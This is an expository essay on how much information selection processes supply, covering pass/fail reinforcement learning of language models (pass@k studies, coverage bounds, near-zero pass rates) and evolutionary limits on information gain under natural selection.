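Kim and Suzuki tested this on 100,000 strings of 64 bits, with 32 bits in the hidden subset. A model that received only the final answers never did better than chance, but one that received the correct earlier results at each step solved the task. When the model had to build on its own intermediate results, early mistakes spoiled the later steps and it failed, even though its training still included the correct labels. It succeeded once they added a filter that held back each level until the model had learned the one below.

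Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had found a similar gap with images. They trained a network to take several images, each containing a line, and output whether the number of upward-sloping lines was odd or even. The network learned much faster when trained on the slope of each line as well as the final answer than when trained on the final answer alone. With enough images, training on the final answer alone made no progress, even when run for 20,000 steps instead of 2,500.

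Whoever writes these labels must already know which bits matter. In Kim and Suzuki's experiment, each example carries 31 labels instead of one, and together they reveal the structure of the solution. A few demonstrations may be enough, however. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), a transformer trained on text in which worked solutions were scarce did not learn 50-bit parity from next-token prediction alone, but it could solve new examples after reinforcement learning.

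### The comparison with P versus NP

Habryka's comparison with P versus NP counts against the claim he first took Steinhardt to be making, that anyone who can check answers efficiently and occasionally produces a right one can build an efficient solver. Random guessing occasionally produces a right answer to any problem with short, checkable solutions, so the claim would imply that P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

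Steinhardt's narrower claim was about most problems of the sort found in machine learning, and P versus NP has little bearing on it. If P and NP differ, some instances of some problems are hard, but these may be rare in practice. Software routinely solves logical formulas with millions of variables, although it can fail on specially constructed formulas with only a few hundred. Even a proof that P and NP differ would not show that hash functions are secure, because their security requires typical instances to be hard, not only the worst ones.

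The parity result holds for a subset chosen at random, so gradient descent on averages fails on nearly all large parities, not just on a few contrived ones. Steinhardt replies that worst-case results predict machine learning badly. That has often been true, but it doesn't apply to this result.

P versus NP was still open in December 2026. An answer in either direction would not settle the 2022 disagreement. Even a fast algorithm for every problem in NP would need a program that recognises good plans, and nobody has a program that recognises good plans for curing cancer safely.

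### Pass rates near zero

A language model that almost never passes and gets only pass/fail verdicts is in a similar position to someone guessing a hash input. At a pass rate of one in 100,000, only about one in 6,250 groups of 16 attempts contains a pass. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a question with no correct attempt contributes nothing to training under any of four policy-gradient methods, including the paper's own. According to *POPE* (2026), larger batches and longer runs don't restart learning on such questions, while the model keeps improving on the easy ones.

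Two theoretical results relate the cost to how often the original model samples a good answer. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, define a coverage coefficient as the largest factor by which the ideal model raises the probability of any answer:

C = max of (probability under the ideal model / probability under the original model).

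If the original model gives the right answer once in 2^40 attempts, and the ideal model, which best balances reward against a KL penalty, gives it half the time, then C is 2^39. Foster and colleagues prove that on some tasks, any method that obtains its candidates by sampling must draw a number of samples roughly proportional to C, unless it has at least an eighth of all possible answers checked. The bound holds when the KL penalty is weak enough and the model has enough adjustable features.

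The proof uses a problem with a single good answer hidden among many. The learner can draw about C answers from the original model, or it can search for the parameter settings that make the hidden answer likely, but the number of tries this search takes grows exponentially with the number of features. The number of verdicts is again not the limiting factor. Foster and colleagues give an algorithm that draws many samples but sends only a limited number of informative ones to the checker.

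Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, count verdicts instead of samples. If the original model answers a question correctly with probability α, the number of verdicts their training method needs grows roughly in proportion to 1/α. A correct answer that is ten bits rarer therefore requires about 1,000 times as many verdicts. Where the original model does little better than random typing, the number can grow exponentially with the length of the answer.

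Working one step at a time can avoid the exponential growth, as in the staged search for a plan. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that when a checker judges the partial answer after each token, the number of verdicts needed grows roughly in proportion to the answer's length. Foster and colleagues get their saving without such a checker by exploring one token at a time, under further assumptions about the ideal model.

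The theorems describe worst cases in simplified models whose internal features are fixed. Real problems share methods, so practice on easy ones can raise the pass rate on hard ones before the model first solves them. This may help explain why hard problems in *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) showed no progress for many training steps and then abruptly went from unsolved to solved.

Developers can also get a model to pass some attempts by making the question easier. Random guessing, for example, passes a four-option multiple-choice question 25 per cent of the time. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) took maths problems that a model had failed 64 times out of 64 and rewrote them in easier formats. The model's accuracy rose, and after training on its successful answers, it also did better on the original versions.

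### New abilities or sharper old ones

Researchers disagree about whether pass/fail training ever adds abilities, or only makes a model do reliably what it could already do on rare occasions. The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If training only makes existing abilities more reliable, the original model should match the trained model's pass@k when k is large.

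Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran this comparison on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the original models solved more with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and maths questions, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. The original models were also fairly likely to write the solutions that the trained models produced. Training on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, did extend what a model could solve.

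Lucky guesses don't explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to 25 primary-school problems that the original model solved less than 5 per cent of the time, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. A guess is even less likely to succeed in programming, where an answer has to pass a set of tests.

If Yue and colleagues are right, pass/fail training supplies only bits that repeated sampling could also have supplied. Selecting for an ability that appears once in 1,024 attempts takes ten bits, so training limited to abilities no rarer than that would fall far short of Steinhardt's thousands of bits.

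Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave the clearest counterexample in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They adapted a puzzle game in which the player builds a machine to sort robots by the coloured tape they carry, and invented a programming language for it that no model could have seen in pretraining. In one family of puzzles, the program had to accept every tape that contained a certain sequence of colours and reject all others. A model with 4 billion parameters failed every puzzle, even with 128 attempts at each.

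Training with only pass/fail rewards made no progress. Rewarding the share of tests that a program passed helped at first, but progress stopped after about 100 steps, with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing every test. The researchers then switched to pass/fail rewards. The pass rate stayed below 1 per cent for about 450 steps, then rose suddenly to nearly 100 per cent.

If the original model made 128 attempts at each of the 100 test puzzles, it failed 12,800 times. Its average pass rate was therefore probably below one in 4,000, which means training supplied at least 12 bits per answer, and possibly many more. In a related set of tasks, the trained models also handled harder and combined versions of what they had practised, but did badly when a problem called for a different kind of solution. Sun and colleagues also cite *ProRL*, a 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues, in which reinforcement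 learning extended what a model could solve on letter puzzles that the original model handled poorly.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that pass@k can hide new abilities. A model that solves a problem one time in eight will almost certainly solve it within 256 attempts. Further training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied and eliminate rare successes on other problems. In their experiment, extending training from 5 to 20 passes through the data raised pass@1 on two difficult tests only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent. The model became able to solve some problems that it had failed 256 times before training, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others.

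Chen and colleagues then gave most weight to problems the model had failed every time, and penalised the failed attempts to make other answers more likely. The table compares the resulting model's pass@256, in per cent, with that of the original model and of a model trained with ordinary policy gradients.

| Test | Original model | Ordinary training | Training weighted towards failures |
|---|---|---|---|
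| MATH-500 | 96.2 | 92.0 | 96.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 78.5 | 68.7 | 78.5 |
| Minerva | 80.9 | 72.4 | 81.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 63.3 |

The method prevents the losses, but the evidence that it adds abilities is weaker. The only large gain is on the AIME, where ten percentage points amount to three problems out of 30. A model with a pass rate of one in 1,000 on a problem would fail 256 attempts in a row 77 per cent of the time, so the model may already have been able to solve some of the newly solvable problems.

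In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) got larger gains with help from a teacher. In each of three rounds, they chose 20 problems that the model solved rarely or not at all in 256 attempts, trained it on a teacher's worked solutions, and then ran ordinary reinforcement learning. Across five models, average pass@256 rose 9.8 percentage points above that of the original models, whereas reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5 points. A few worked solutions were enough to start the search, but the missing information came from the teacher.

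Two other papers support the sharpening view for ordinary pass/fail training. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that such training can erase rare correct answers that the original model could still reach, though its evidence comes from one family of models. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training changed which answers a model gave but left its internal representation of arithmetic errors largely intact.

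These findings are compatible. Pass/fail verdicts alone mostly reinforce what a model already does occasionally, and the clearest new abilities appeared when researchers also supplied partial credit or worked solutions. But the experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters and modest amounts of training, so they are weak evidence about what the largest training runs can achieve.

### The examples from 2022

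Habryka gave three examples of tasks where success is easy to recognise but hard to achieve: driving without accidents, writing a novel as good as Harry Potter, and hacking a computer system. The tasks differ in how much one can learn from a failed attempt and in how easily one can recognise success.

Hacking offers a lot of partial credit, because an attacker can see when a program crashes, when a password works and when one machine gives access to another. A model can therefore learn from attempts that never reach their target.

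Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, but they still have accidents. Driving also offers partial credit, since engineers can learn from near misses and hard braking long before a collision. But recognising success is harder than Habryka suggested. It is easy to see whether a single trip ended in a crash, but human drivers in the United States have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a system has a lower rate takes about 300 million miles without a fatal crash.

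Language models can write a book-length story, but people have no agreed test of whether it is a good novel. Readers can compare drafts, so the task allows partial credit, but the comparisons are slow and tastes differ. A lack of progress on novels would therefore be weak evidence about progress on tasks with a reliable checker.

Ngo guessed that the argument about rare and dangerous plans fails for his example, the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematics is unusually favourable to search, which is a good reason to treat it differently. A long proof breaks into lemmas that one can check separately, and a proof checker can reject a wrong step with near-perfect reliability. A plan to cure cancer has few such intermediate checks and, unlike a correct proof, can achieve its stated goal while doing harm elsewhere.

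## Natural selection

Natural selection produced human brains from single cells, although its only feedback is which organisms survive and how many offspring they leave. Gene variants that help their carriers leave more offspring become more common. Selection gives partial credit, because slightly fitter organisms leave slightly more offspring on average, and each generation starts from the last, as in a staged search. Since at least 1961, biologists have been estimating how many bits this process supplies.

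### One bit per generation

Suppose every pair of parents has four offspring, of which two survive to breed. Even if every carrier of some gene variant survives, the variant's share of the population can at most double each generation. A variant that starts in one organism in 1,024 therefore needs at least ten generations to spread to the whole population, which is at most one selection bit per generation. If each pair has 16 offspring and two survive, the share can rise at most eightfold per generation, which is three bits. The real rate is lower because many deaths have nothing to do with genes.

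The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane approached the question through the number of deaths in *The Cost of Natural Selection* (1957). In a simple version of the calculation, a share p of the population carries a favourable variant, and selection kills a small fraction s of the others in each generation. The deaths amount to s(1 − p) of the population, and they raise p by about s × p(1 − p). Each unit of progress thus costs 1/p in deaths. Adding this up from the starting share p₀ to 1 gives

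total deaths = ln(1/p₀) × population size.

The number of deaths needed for a variant to spread through a population does not depend on the strength of selection. A variant that starts at a frequency of one in 1,024 requires deaths totalling 6.9 times the population, whether it takes a hundred generations or ten thousand. Its spread supplies 10 bits, so each bit requires deaths equal to about 0.69 times the population.

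Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, estimated that animals had accumulated on the order of 10^8 bits of genetic information in the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian period. He counted this information in much the same way as selection bits, with chance as the baseline. He based the estimate on the fitness that a population loses while better variants replace worse ones, which is proportional to the rate at which information accumulates. He put this loss at 0.199 on a logarithmic scale. That is equivalent to selection removing 18 per cent of each generation, which supplies log₂(1/0.82), or 0.29 bits per generation. At that rate, accumulating 10^8 bits takes about 350 million generations.

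Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution: Postscript*, restates and defends a limit he first published in 1995 on how fast a species can gain information through selection. He counts only information that shows in the organisms themselves. If a species goes from half blue-eyed and half brown-eyed to all blue-eyed, it has gained one bit. Halving the spread of body weights also counts as one bit. With N offspring per pair, the long-term gain is at most about log₂(N/2) bits per generation, shared among all the traits under selection. If the brain received a tenth of a bit in each of 100 million generations, the design of an animal brain would contain at most about 10 million bits.

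Worden argues that the limit also holds for sexual reproduction, though he concedes that his mathematics is not rigorous. A species can exceed the limit for a while. For example, if moles lost their eyes because one gene switched off eye development, their descendants could regain them within a few generations, much as the 50-bit password in Wentworth's example unlocks a million-bit message.

### What recombination adds

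The physicist David MacKay disputed the limit in 1999 with a model in which a genome has G positions, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles in each generation, and then the less fit half dies. The population gains up to about 1 bit per generation if mutation is the only source of variation, and on the order of √G bits if children mix the genomes of two parents (recombination).

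Random genomes of 10,000 positions have 5,000 good positions on average, with a standard deviation of 50. The fitter half of a large population averages 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, so killing the other half raises the average by 40 good positions. Children that take a random half of their positions from each parent are as fit on average as their parents, and the mixing restores most of the spread, so the next generation can gain about 40 more. Without mixing, copies of the best few genomes soon take over the population. Further gains then depend on new mutations, most of which are harmful.

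A puzzle from Wei Dai, a commenter on Yudkowsky's *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007), helps to explain how one halving can gain 40 good positions despite the one-bit limit. A student must guess the answers to 10,000 true/false questions, and a friend who has seen the answers can send only one bit. The friend reports whether "true" or "false" is the more common answer, and the student gives that answer to every question. On average this yields about 40 more right answers than guessing. The student still can't tell which answers are right, and a blind guesser would do at least as well about one time in five.

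After ten generations, the genomes in MacKay's model average about 5,400 good positions, which a random genome reaches about once in 2^50. Ten halvings have therefore supplied about 50 selection bits, five times the ten that the one-bit limit allows. No variant has more than doubled its share in any generation, but thousands have become slightly more common at the same time, and recombination has brought them together in genomes that no earlier organism had.

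Selection also provides enough feedback for this. It acts on each organism separately, and Wei Dai calculated that choosing which half of a population of N survives can convey close to N bits. He concluded that the gain per generation is at most on the order of √G or N, whichever is smaller.

Worden replies that fitness is nothing like a sum. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell stops if one enzyme fails, so he thinks fitness is at least a product of many terms. This objection is weaker than it looks, because MacKay's model uses only the ranking of the organisms. If each good position multiplied fitness by 1.01 instead of adding to it, the same organisms would die. Worden's stronger argument is that the parts of an eye or a brain have to fit together, so a change may help only in combination with others.

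In *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, Peck and Waxman (2025) describe the extreme case, in which changing any site in the genome alters the effects of changes at all the others. Beneficial mutations spread one after another until no single change helps. For a genome with L sites, this takes only about ln(3L − 1) mutations, or about 17 for a bacterium with 5 million sites. Evolution then stops, having changed only about one site in 300,000.

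The same example shows why it's hard to measure how much information a real genome contains. A common method counts two bits for every site where selection removes changes. In the extreme case, every change does harm, so the method gives 10 million bits even though nearly all of the sequence is random. For humans, it gives at least 49 megabytes. Peck and Waxman consider the method unreliable because interactions between genes are widespread.

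### A bound that grows with the population

Real traits often depend on many variants with small effects, which is closer to MacKay's model. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, prove a bound that allows for such traits as well as for interacting genes. They measure information as the KL divergence between the populations that evolution tends to produce with selection and those it would produce without it. In a population of N organisms,

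bits gained per generation ≤ k × N × C,

where k is the number of selected parents each organism has, 1 or 2. The cost of selection, C, is the KL divergence between parents chosen by selection and parents chosen at random. If only the fitter half breeds, C is 1 bit. A thousand organisms that reproduce sexually could then gain at most 2,000 bits per generation, whereas the older limits allowed only 1.

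Selection comes close to this bound only when it is weak. Suppose one organism in 1,024 carries a new variant. To guarantee that the variant takes over at once, selection must let only that organism breed, which gains 10 bits at a cost of 10 bits, or one bit per unit of cost. Very weak selection makes the variant only slightly more likely to take over eventually, but it can gain up to N bits per unit of cost. Strong selection is less efficient because much of its cost goes into making the variant spread faster, which doesn't affect the final outcome. Hledík and colleagues say that Kimura's and Worden's limits were much stricter because their models left out chance.

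With 10,000 breeding humans, each with two selected parents, and a cost of 0.03, the bound is 600 bits per generation. Over a million generations, that could add up to 600 million bits, a tenth of the human genome's maximum capacity. At one bit per unit of cost, the total would be only 30,000 bits. Hledík and colleagues doubt that humans gained close to 600 million bits from selection, because some selection was probably strong and some may have reversed earlier changes.

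### Keeping information despite mutation

Copying errors keep destroying genetic information, so a genome may store little even if selection adds information quickly. In his 2007 post, Yudkowsky tried to calculate how much a mammal's genome can keep. About one DNA base in 100 million mutates per generation. A mutation that always kills causes a death immediately, while one that kills one carrier in 10,000 may spread to 10,000 organisms before it causes a death. He concluded that every harmful mutation leads to one death, however mild its effect. If selection supplies about 1 bit per generation, it can protect at most about 10^8 bases. At two bits each, these hold 25 megabytes, and most of the human genome's 3 billion bases would have to be junk.

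Yudkowsky wrote a simulation to check this, and added a warning to the post when the results contradicted his claim. A later summary on LessWrong explains why he was wrong. Even if each mutation causes one death, a single death can remove many mutations, because the organisms that carry the most are the most likely to die.

Suppose all 3 billion bases matter, so that each child has 30 new harmful mutations. If organisms carry M harmful mutations on average, the standard deviation of that number is about √M, and removing the worse half of each generation lowers the average by 0.8√M. This reduction balances the 30 new mutations when M is about 1,400, or one base in two million. The calculation assumes random mating and perfect removal of the less fit half, which no real species achieves, but it shows that 25 megabytes isn't a general limit.

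Recombination is essential to this result. Without it, and with half the offspring surviving, a population can stay free of errors only if at least half of its offspring have no new mutations. For a genome of L positions with mutation rate u, that requires e^(−Lu) ≥ 1/2, so L can be at most 0.69/u. One commenter removed recombination from Yudkowsky's simulation and got results close to this formula:

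| Mutation rate per position | Limit from the formula, in bits | Bits kept in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 6 |
| 0.05 | 13.9 | 12–13 |
| 0.025 | 27.7 | 27 |

With recombination and random mating, the simulation kept 20 bits at a mutation rate (u) of 0.1. Wei Dai ran a faster version and found that the number of bits kept was proportional to 1/u², so halving the mutation rate quadrupled it.

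Watkins's *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel* derives the same pattern from a thought experiment. A prisoner can send messages only by breeding and releasing fruit flies, and a friend outside catches one fly and reads its genome. The longest message the friend can receive measures how much information selection can put into a single fly. With recombination and a very long genome, this limit is about 0.115/u² bits, where u is the mutation rate. When u is one in 1,000, that is 115,000 bits, compared with 690 for a short genome that selection keeps free of errors. Each position in the long genome is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong, but there are enough positions to carry a long message.

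In the comments on the 2007 post, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked whether evolution could exceed Yudkowsky's limit by using an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy to a message so that it can be recovered after damage. Yudkowsky thought that no such code had ever evolved. Watkins describes genomes that spread their information thinly as error-correcting codes "in a sense", although they need recombination and a population larger than about 1/(4u).

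Hledík and colleagues calculated how much information a smaller population can keep per unit of selection cost. For population size N and mutation rate u, strong selection keeps about 0.69/u bits per unit, while weak selection keeps up to N/(u(1 + 4Nu)). With a population of 10,000 and a mutation rate of one in 100 million, these are 69 million bits and about a trillion bits. The human genome can hold at most 6 billion bits, so its length may be a tighter limit than mutation. In a simulation of 40 organisms with 1,000 positions each, weak selection kept 88 bits with a selection cost of 0.0012 bits per generation.

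Nobody has yet proved a general bound on the amount of information that natural selection can maintain. Yudkowsky's calculation fails, but the human genome may still contain no more than 25 megabytes of meaningful information.

### Evolution and a programmer

In an online exchange, one participant guessed that a person could supply far more bits in a day than evolution supplies in a generation. When asked to count, they estimated 1 bit for children who die, 26.5 for the one sperm in 100 million that reaches the egg, and 10 for men who have a thousand times as many children as others. They doubled the total from 37.5 to 75 bits to be safe. They said they could write 1,000 lines of code in a day, each probably containing more than 75 bits, and so supply a thousand times as many bits as a generation of evolution.

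The other participant thought 1 to 5 bits was closer to what people mean when they call evolution slow. The lower range is more plausible. As a commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out, a sperm's genes hardly affect whether it reaches the egg, so most of the 26.5 bits are luck. The typical advantage of successful fathers is probably worth 1 to 3 bits, not 10.

But the comparison mixes two quantities. The figure for evolution measures how strongly one generation of selection favours some organisms over others, while the figure for the programmer measures how unlikely the finished code would be if someone typed at random. Most of the programmer's bits come from what they already knew. A day's work might amount to only a few bits if it were measured against the code another competent programmer would write for the same task. The figure for evolution also leaves out population size, which can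 multiply the gain when many variants spread at once.

The other participant's main reply was that evolution applies a much better test, because it tries out a complete organism in a complex environment, whereas a programmer can't do 75 bits of selection in a day for brain designs that produce intelligence. The point about the test is fair. Natural selection favours survival and reproduction themselves, not a proxy for them, so there is no gap between test and target for an organism to exploit. For someone who wants intelligence, however, reproductive success is a proxy, and in many species simpler brains lead to more reproduction.

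### How far the limits apply to training

The limits on the rate of gain restrict how many bits selection can supply with given resources. More generations can supply more bits, and under the bound proved by Hledík and colleagues, so can a larger population. The limit of one bit per generation holds if organisms pass on their genomes whole and half of the offspring die, but with recombination the gain can exceed it.

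The limit of 0.69/u on what a population can keep, where u is the mutation rate, is closer to a fundamental obstacle. More accurate copying raises it, but more generations never do. If selection can be stronger than one half, a larger population also helps, though without recombination the amount kept grows only with the logarithm of the population's size. The early stop in Peck and Waxman's extreme case is also a ceiling, but it assumes that every site affects every other and that mutations spread one at a time.

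Gradient training doesn't have the mutation problem, because computers can copy a model's parameters without errors and developers can return to a saved version. Later training can overwrite earlier skills, but not at a fixed, unchangeable rate per parameter.

The population models also leave out the gradient, which gives a useful direction for every parameter at once. Selection can't act on a useful variant until it arises by chance. At Chinchilla's average of 0.08 learned bits per token, Kimura's 10^8 bits correspond to about 1.25 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of Chinchilla's training text. The two bit counts use different baselines, so this doesn't mean the model learned more than evolution did.

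Reinforcement learning on pass/fail tasks is closer to natural selection, because each attempt gets one result, much as each organism lives or dies. But an update combines what was useful in many successful attempts, which resembles recombination more than copying the single best attempt. So a limit of one bit per generation is no reason to expect a limit of one bit per training step.
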